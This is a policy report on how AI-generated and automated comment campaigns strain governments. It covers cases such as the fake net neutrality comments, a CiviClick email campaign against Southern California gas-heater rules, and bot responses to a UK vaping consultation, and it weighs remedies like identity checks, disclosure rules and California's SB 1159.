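| Shorter requests | Stockport Council in England asks for clear, concise wording | People with complicated cases, if a request becomes a strict limit |
| Fixed forms and identity checks | The CFPB strengthened its identity protections | People whose problem fits no category, or who lack documents |
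| Blocked or closed online channels | Japanese authorities blocked some Internet addresses from a consultation | People who share a connection with a heavy user, or cannot come in person |
| AI sorting | AI tools analyze opinions in English planning consultations | People who make a rare point |

A fee discourages some requests, as the effort of writing did before AI, but it burdens people unequally. Writing a letter by hand took a tenant and a landlord an evening each. A $30 fee may stop the tenant, while a trade association could easily afford $3,000 for 100 requests. Fees can therefore add to organized interests' existing advantages.

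Stockport Council's *Using AI to contact the council* tells residents to check that they are asking only for information they want, closely following wording that the ICO offers to public bodies. Such advice doesn't stop anyone from being heard, but a strict word limit could. It would be hardest on people who struggle to be brief and write without a chatbot, and it might not even deter AI users, because chatbots are good at shortening text.

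Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications* points out that British authorities can already refuse a freedom-of-information request that would cost too much to answer, or one that is vexatious or repeated. Parliament wrote these rules before people could generate requests with AI. An official who treats a long, clumsy AI-written request as vexatious may be turning away someone who had a fair question but used a poor tool.

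MPs have fewer formal options, so they limit contact informally. Some no longer hold face-to-face meetings with constituents, according to Warhurst. The MP for Northampton South, who receives more than 500 e-mails a week, writes in PoliticsHome that some colleagues reportedly ignore e-mail and answer only posted letters. That would favor older people and anyone else used to writing letters. Davey wants MPs to use AI to answer mass campaigns so that staff have more time for people who need help, but almost half the respondents in a poll Davey cites opposed MPs using AI at all. Constituents already complain about generic replies, even when their own e-mails were copied and pasted.

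mySociety prefers to make one answer serve many people. On its website WhatDoTheyKnow, anyone can read the replies to other people's freedom-of-information requests, so the next person with the same question need not ask it. Where an office must still choose, mySociety wants it to do so openly and by a rule that fits its purpose. The ICO gives priority to freedom-of-information complaints with a wider public benefit. The British Academy, which funds research, chooses partly by lot among applicants who score above a certain level, so a slightly more polished application brings no advantage.

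Schmitz and colleagues recommend secure digital identity for the services most at risk. It would let an office limit requests per person, and it could fill in what the government already knows, which would make applying easier for people entitled to help. But building such systems can take years, while a government can impose a fee almost at once. They therefore expect many governments to fall back on fees and similar barriers when requests surge.

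## Case reports of AI campaigns by organized interests

Some of the mail that officials struggle to read comes from campaigns that firms and advocacy groups pay for. Most evidence about these campaigns comes from journalists, public records and the organizers' own publicity. This evidence can show that someone sent thousands of false comments, but it rarely shows whether AI wrote them or whether they changed a decision.

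### Business influence and fake comments before AI

Businesses had more influence over US regulations than other commenters long before language models. In 2006, Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee published *A Bias Towards Business?*, a study of more than 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments on them from 1994 to 2001. Agencies tended to change their final rules in the direction business commenters wanted, but not in the direction others wanted. The rules were obscure and drew few comments, so businesses did not need mass mailings to get their way. The study cannot show whether businesses succeeded because they had better information or because agencies wanted to please them.

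Steven Balla and colleagues reported in 2020 that the US Environmental Protection Agency was generally less responsive to mass comment campaigns, which are organized efforts that produce many similar submissions, than to other comments. Additional copies of a letter give an agency no new points to answer. But campaigns also form around controversial rules, on which an agency may already have decided, and that could explain part of the difference.

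Some campaigns are astroturfing, meaning that the organizers make them look like spontaneous public opinion. The largest known case concerned net neutrality, the principle that Internet providers should treat all traffic alike. In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed repealing its net neutrality rules and received more than 22 million comments. The New York Attorney General concluded in a 2021 report that nearly 18 million of them were fake. Broadband companies had funded a $4.2 million campaign that produced more than 8.5 million of the fake comments. Its contractors were supposed to recruit real people with offers such as gift cards, but most faked people's consent instead. The Attorney General found no evidence that the broadband companies knew this. A 19-year-old college student used software to file more than 7.7 million comments supporting the rules under made-up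 names.

The FCC voted for repeal that December. The fake comments probably did not decide the vote, since the commission had proposed the repeal before they arrived and said it did not rely on comments without substance.

Fake comments were therefore already very cheap before generative AI, so the technology can save their organizers little money, but it could make the comments harder to detect. In 2017, the data scientist Jeff Kao identified 1.3 million comments in favor of repeal as probable fakes because they were built from interchangeable phrases, like a form letter with synonyms swapped in. A language model could write as many comments without reusing phrases in this way.

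### The Southern California vote on gas heaters

The best-known case of alleged AI astroturfing concerns the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air quality for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025, its board voted on two rules for furnaces and water heaters, which emit smog-forming nitrogen oxides when they burn gas. According to Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, the rules set targets for electric heat pumps to make up 30% of heater sales by 2027 and 90% by 2036. Manufacturers would have paid a fee of $50 to $500 for each gas appliance they sold. Residents could still have bought gas heaters, though probably at a higher price. The district estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths and more than 10,000 new cases of asthma.

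Before the vote, the district received more than 20,000 e-mails opposing the rules. It usually gets only a handful of comments on an agenda item. The board rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5 and sent them back to a committee.

The *Los Angeles Times* used public records to trace the e-mails to CiviClick, a Washington, D.C., company that advertises itself as an AI-powered platform for grassroots advocacy. According to the investigation, republished by Government Technology as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, public affairs consultant Matt Klink ran the campaign. Klink is also a partner at a large lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, a leading opponent of the rules. He did not answer the newspaper's questions about who paid for the campaign or how much it cost, so the link to the gas company remains circumstantial.

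Chazz Clevinger, CiviClick's chief executive, and Klink had already described their methods in a sponsored interview, Campaigns and Elections' *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California*. Clevinger said the firm contacted more than half a million people from its "database of advocates". If 20,000 messages resulted, about 4% of those people responded. That would be a high rate for strangers, but less surprising for people who had taken part in earlier campaigns. Partway through, the district amended the rules, and its staff pointed out that people were commenting on the old version. CiviClick then ran a second round, which Klink said produced three times as many e-mails as the first.

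In the interview, Klink said the aim was to get "real emails from real voters". He later told the *Los Angeles Times* that the district had done a poor job of informing residents about the cost of the rules, and that CiviClick had made it easy for them to voice their concerns. On his account, the campaign helped busy people comment on a technical rule that affected them, as optimists hope AI tools will do.

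### Whether people wrote the comments and whether AI did

District staff became suspicious partly because one e-mail thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own agency had drafted. Several messages also came from the same CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people. Staff contacted 172 of the named senders to ask whether they knew about the messages. Of the five who replied, two confirmed that they had sent a letter, and three said they knew nothing about it.

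Five replies are far too few to estimate how many of the 20,000 messages were false. Even if the five were a random sample of all the senders, the share who knew nothing about the messages could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 95%. They were probably not a random sample, because someone who learns that a stranger has used her name has more reason to reply than someone who remembers clicking "send", and other people may have taken the district's inquiry for spam. The district said it could not draw a definitive conclusion. But unless all three people who denied involvement had forgotten, the campaign used some people's names without their knowledge.

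The evidence that AI wrote the messages is weaker still. Wilkins notes in *Barrage of Emails From AI Politics Platform Defeats Clean Air Initiative* that CiviClick advertises an AI message generator with unlimited subject lines and texts, but that it is unclear where the campaign used AI. Clevinger later denied using AI in this campaign, though he confirmed that the company offers clients AI tools for personalizing messages. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, which supported the rules, told Takemura he was highly skeptical of the denial. Clevinger had said in the sponsored interview that the firm sent personalized messages with "individual storytelling" instead of form letters. AI could have written these messages, but so could staff using templates.

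An investigation with access to the company's records could answer both questions. In February 2026, advocates asked California's attorney general and the Los Angeles district attorney to open one. They also gave residents a tool to check whether someone had sent a comment in their name, according to CleanTechnica's *Advocates Call on California Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate*. Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) reports that 22 state and local officials made a similar request the next month. No formal investigation had begun when Takemura wrote about the case that March.

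### Whether the e-mails changed the vote

People at the agency told the *Los Angeles Times* that the e-mails almost certainly influenced the board. Klink said CiviClick's work "made the ultimate difference". But consultants have an interest in claiming credit for a victory, especially in an article that promotes the service they used, and the agency's supporters have an interest in blaming fraud for a defeat.

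The board also faced other pressure. In the weeks before the vote, the federal prosecutor for the region warned that his office would go to court to challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances. Almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups opposed the rules, by Klink's count. About 250 people attended the board meeting in person or online, and many of the opponents worried about the cost of new appliances and home upgrades. The Orange County Board of Supervisors' press release *The People finally win with latest AQMD ruling* (2025) credited the people who spoke against the rules with defeating them and treated the result as a victory for ordinary residents.

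Clevinger said his side had won by one vote, but if one member had switched sides, the result would have been a 6–6 tie. The rules needed at least two more supporters for a majority. Showing that the e-mails caused the defeat would therefore require identifying two members who would otherwise have voted yes. They can't be identified from the timing of the vote, but they might be from their private notes or a record of what they intended before the e-mails arrived.

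The e-mails may still have mattered more here than they would have in a federal agency. The board consists of politicians, many of whom face voters in other elected posts, and they were used to hearing almost nothing from the public. In Michigan, a few dozen phone calls changed state legislators' votes on a bill that had drawn little attention. Twenty thousand messages could have had a similar effect on a local board, even if experienced federal officials would have disregarded them.

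If the e-mails did change the vote, the two people who confirmed their letters helped influence the decision, while the three who denied writing had their names used to give the campaign's client influence.

### Automated answers to a UK consultation

From October to December 2023, the UK government asked the public about raising the age of sale for tobacco and restricting vapes, including a possible ban on disposable ones. According to its *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024), automated programs submitted 90,835 of the 118,756 responses, or 76%. These responses did not follow the path that a person filling in the form would take, many were duplicates, and they arrived at high frequency from a small number of Internet addresses. Officials removed the suspected false responses before counting the results.

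Public health researchers Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore used a freedom-of-information request to investigate responses to the UK's consultation on disposable vapes, and published their study in *Tobacco Control* in October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) describes it in detail. All but two of the 90,835 suspect responses answered just three questions, almost all opposed restrictions on disposable vapes, and none contained written text. If officials had counted every response as genuine, 81.3% of respondents would have appeared to oppose the restrictions, but 79.6% supported them once the suspect responses were excluded.

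*The Guardian* described the responses as the work of AI bots, but the study does not identify the technology. The case is good evidence of automation but not of AI, because a short script could tick the same three boxes 90,000 times without a language model. Someone might have used a chatbot to write that script, since ChatGPT had been available for almost a year, but there is no evidence of it.

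Nobody has identified the sponsor. Maani and Gilmore say the scale and consistency of the responses suggest a coordinated campaign, which would fit the tobacco industry's past conduct. In an earlier consultation on plain cigarette packaging, 665,989 of 668,433 responses came from campaigns. But the vaping industry, a retailer or an individual who disliked the ban could also have run the script.

The researchers could not check the government's classification because the government refused to release the technical data. A campaign website that collected real people's answers to three questions and forwarded them from its own servers might leave much the same traces as a bot. The government called its identification unambiguous, and the uniformity of the answers supports it, but only the technical data could rule out such a website.

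The ban went ahead despite the false responses, but the genuine respondents may not have had much influence. On November 7, a month before the consultation closed, the King's Speech announced legislation on most of the proposals. The government says the consultation informed and strengthened its decision, but might well have made the same decision without it.

The British case was easy to catch because the automation was crude. If the sponsor had used a language model to answer every question, write plausible comments and spread the responses over many addresses, the government's checks might have missed them. Maani told *The Guardian* that the threat is campaigns like this, which officials fail to catch and so do not know about. A small number of proven cases is therefore weak evidence that AI campaigns are rare.

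### Reports from other places

Other American disputes over energy have produced similar complaints. In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to e-mails supporting a gas pipeline and learned that the constituents named as senders had not sent them. CiviClick had helped produce the campaign. In the San Francisco Bay Area, regulators received comments against air-quality rules in the names of ten people who said they had never sent them. The firm behind that campaign, Speak4, also advertises AI tools. These denials are further evidence that some campaigns misuse people's names, but as in Southern California, the number of false messages and the role of AI are unclear.

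The evidence from Ohio is weaker. SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) describes seemingly fake comments that promote fossil fuels and attack renewable energy, and says regulators have done little about them. Some reportedly carried the names of people who had not authorized them or who do not exist. A campaign could produce such comments with AI, but contractors produced millions of fake comments without it in 2017.

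### Whether AI gives organized interests an advantage

The Southern California campaign needed money, a database of half a million people, six months of work and someone who understood how the board was chosen. Clevinger said that poor funding and planning are the main reasons campaigns fail. The case suggests that the claim that AI leaves the field to organized interests is wrong to assume that writing letters was what held their campaigns back. A tenants' group with a chatbot could write letters as good as CiviClick's, but it would have nobody to send them on its behalf and no list of people to ask.

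The industry also put much of its effort into work that AI letters do not replace. Environmental Health News' *Gas industry campaigns against California clean air rule* reports that after lobbying, and before the board voted, the district replaced a proposed full ban on new gas appliances with phased targets. Southern California Gas and its allies encouraged mayors to testify and pass resolutions. Groups allied with the industry also sued the district to weaken its authority over such rules, according to Floodlight's *The gas lobby is weakening Southern California’s boldest clean-air plan in decades*. Lobbying may not have been the only reason the proposal was softened, but access, legal work and allies in office probably gave the industry influence that no number of e-mails could have. Yackee and Yackee similarly found that businesses did well on rules that hardly anyone else noticed.

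Small groups can gain from AI too. People who used it to write complaints about financial firms were more likely to win relief, and language models readily produce the procedural arguments that agencies have to answer. A neighborhood group that cannot afford a lawyer might use a model to find a contradiction in a 300-page rule. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* mentions a British service that takes a citizen's objection and sends it to every housing project under review. But the customers in the complaint study were not competing against a lobbyist, and the objection service may mostly help homeowners who already know how to oppose new housing. There is no good evidence yet of a small group using AI to defeat a well-funded opponent over a regulation.

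Both sides of the California dispute included organized interests and ordinary citizens. Supporters of the rules also sent thousands of comments. Earthjustice, an environmental law group, asks visitors to its campaign page *Tell Bay Area air regulators to protect home appliance rules* to send regulators a letter. Environmental groups have staff and money, so they are organized interests too, even when many ordinary people agree with them. Some residents who opposed the rules had real worries about cost and no connection to the gas industry.

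A more convincing reason to expect AI to help the best-connected interests is that they would lose least if officials stopped trusting letters. Plummer warns that each additional AI comment makes all comments less credible. Comments could lose credibility even if the industry never used AI, as long as officials suspected it had. Citizens may also become discouraged, as some did in Schiff and Schiff's experiment when they read that AI could flood legislators with messages.

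If the Southern California board takes up the proposed rules again, the district could test part of this by surveying a random sample of residents and comparing their answers with the 2025 e-mails. If most residents opposed the rules after reading an accurate description, the campaign would have exaggerated how many people cared enough to write, but not which side most residents were on. If most supported the rules, the e-mails would have misrepresented public opinion to the board.

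### Remedies and their cost to ordinary commenters

The simplest remedy is to ask a sample of the named senders whether they sent the messages. This requires nothing from most commenters, but it can easily fail if few people reply, as the district found. About 100 replies would be enough to estimate the share of false messages to within about ten percentage points, but at the response rate the district got, it would have had to contact some 3,400 people. Telephone calls or letters might get more replies than e-mail, though people who reply could still differ from those who don't.

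Checking everyone in advance is more thorough but puts a greater burden on the public. The district is considering a secure comment portal and a requirement that all senders prove they are human. Planning Magazine reports other suggestions, such as asking senders for their ZIP code or their stake in the issue. A ZIP code is quick to give, but it would not have stopped the net neutrality contractors, who had lists of real names and addresses. Proof of identity would stop more impersonation, but it would also deter people who lack documents, distrust the agency or fear that their data will leak. One compromise is to verify people's identities and then let them comment anonymously, but they would still have to trust whoever holds the records.

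Bot Mutiny reports that Azzurra Moores of the British think tank Demos told *The Guardian* that any measure that keeps out bots also hinders real people. A tenant who gives up at a login page never submits her one comment, while a paid campaign can assign staff to help its supporters log in.

Ireland's health department consulted the public on vaping in 2023 and 2024 and received 15,821 responses. The Irish Times (2024) reports that the department could not tell whether any were fraudulent because it had collected no identifying information. It accepted responses from anyone who ticked a box to say they lived in Ireland, even though a US lobbying group with links to the tobacco industry had publicized the consultation.

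Officials can make the opposite mistake and dismiss real people as bots. According to an opinion article in The Critic, a British magazine, a commentator suggested that the European Commission disregard a consultation on vape taxes because of suspected bots. Within hours, journalists at a website about reducing the harm from smoking published an analysis of the responses, which they had been working on for weeks. They found little repeated text and no suspicious surges. This is evidence against a crude campaign like the British one, but it does not rule out AI-written comments, which need not repeat one another. As models improve, officials and genuine commenters will both find it harder to prove whether a person wrote a comment.

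California State Senate's *SB 1159* (2026) provides that words such as "person" and "member of the public" in the state's open-government laws do not include AI systems. LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026) records no votes against the bill, which became law on September 30, 2026. Its sponsor, State Senator Christopher Cabaldon, argues that officials can't know what matters to the public if AI reduces the effort of commenting to zero.

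The law gives agencies a reason to ignore comments that come from a machine alone, but no means of recognizing them. It would have done little about the e-mails in Southern California, which arrived under the names of real people. According to a California State Assembly analysis, two civil liberties groups opposed the bill because they said it put up barriers to participation without doing much about fraud. The analysis also proposed an amendment to protect people who use AI to help them comment. The distinction between machine-generated and AI-assisted comments is important for a cleaner or tenant who needs help putting their views in writing.

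Disclosure rules can put more of the burden on the organizers. California has required some automated accounts to identify themselves since 2019, but the rule may not cover a paid campaign that sends e-mails in residents' names. The British consultation asked respondents to declare any links to the tobacco industry, and 307 did, but it did not ask about the vaping industry. Even a broader question would miss people who have no financial interest but send a company's words. The journalist Melissa Davey (2023) reports in *Quarter of submissions from vape users to Australian inquiry parrot text* that 26% of submissions from individual vape users to a 2023 Australian consultation contained text from an industry campaign's template.

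A more useful rule would apply to the firm that sends the messages. It could require the firm to name its client, keep a record of each person's consent and show those records to the agency on request. The New York Attorney General made similar recommendations after the net neutrality case, including that campaigns make sure they have valid consent. A company like CiviClick could absorb the cost, and a resident writing on her own would have nothing extra to do. Small volunteer groups would need an exemption or a very simple form. The rule would not cover anyone who sends false comments without hiring a firm, as the college student did in 2017, so agencies would still need their own checks.
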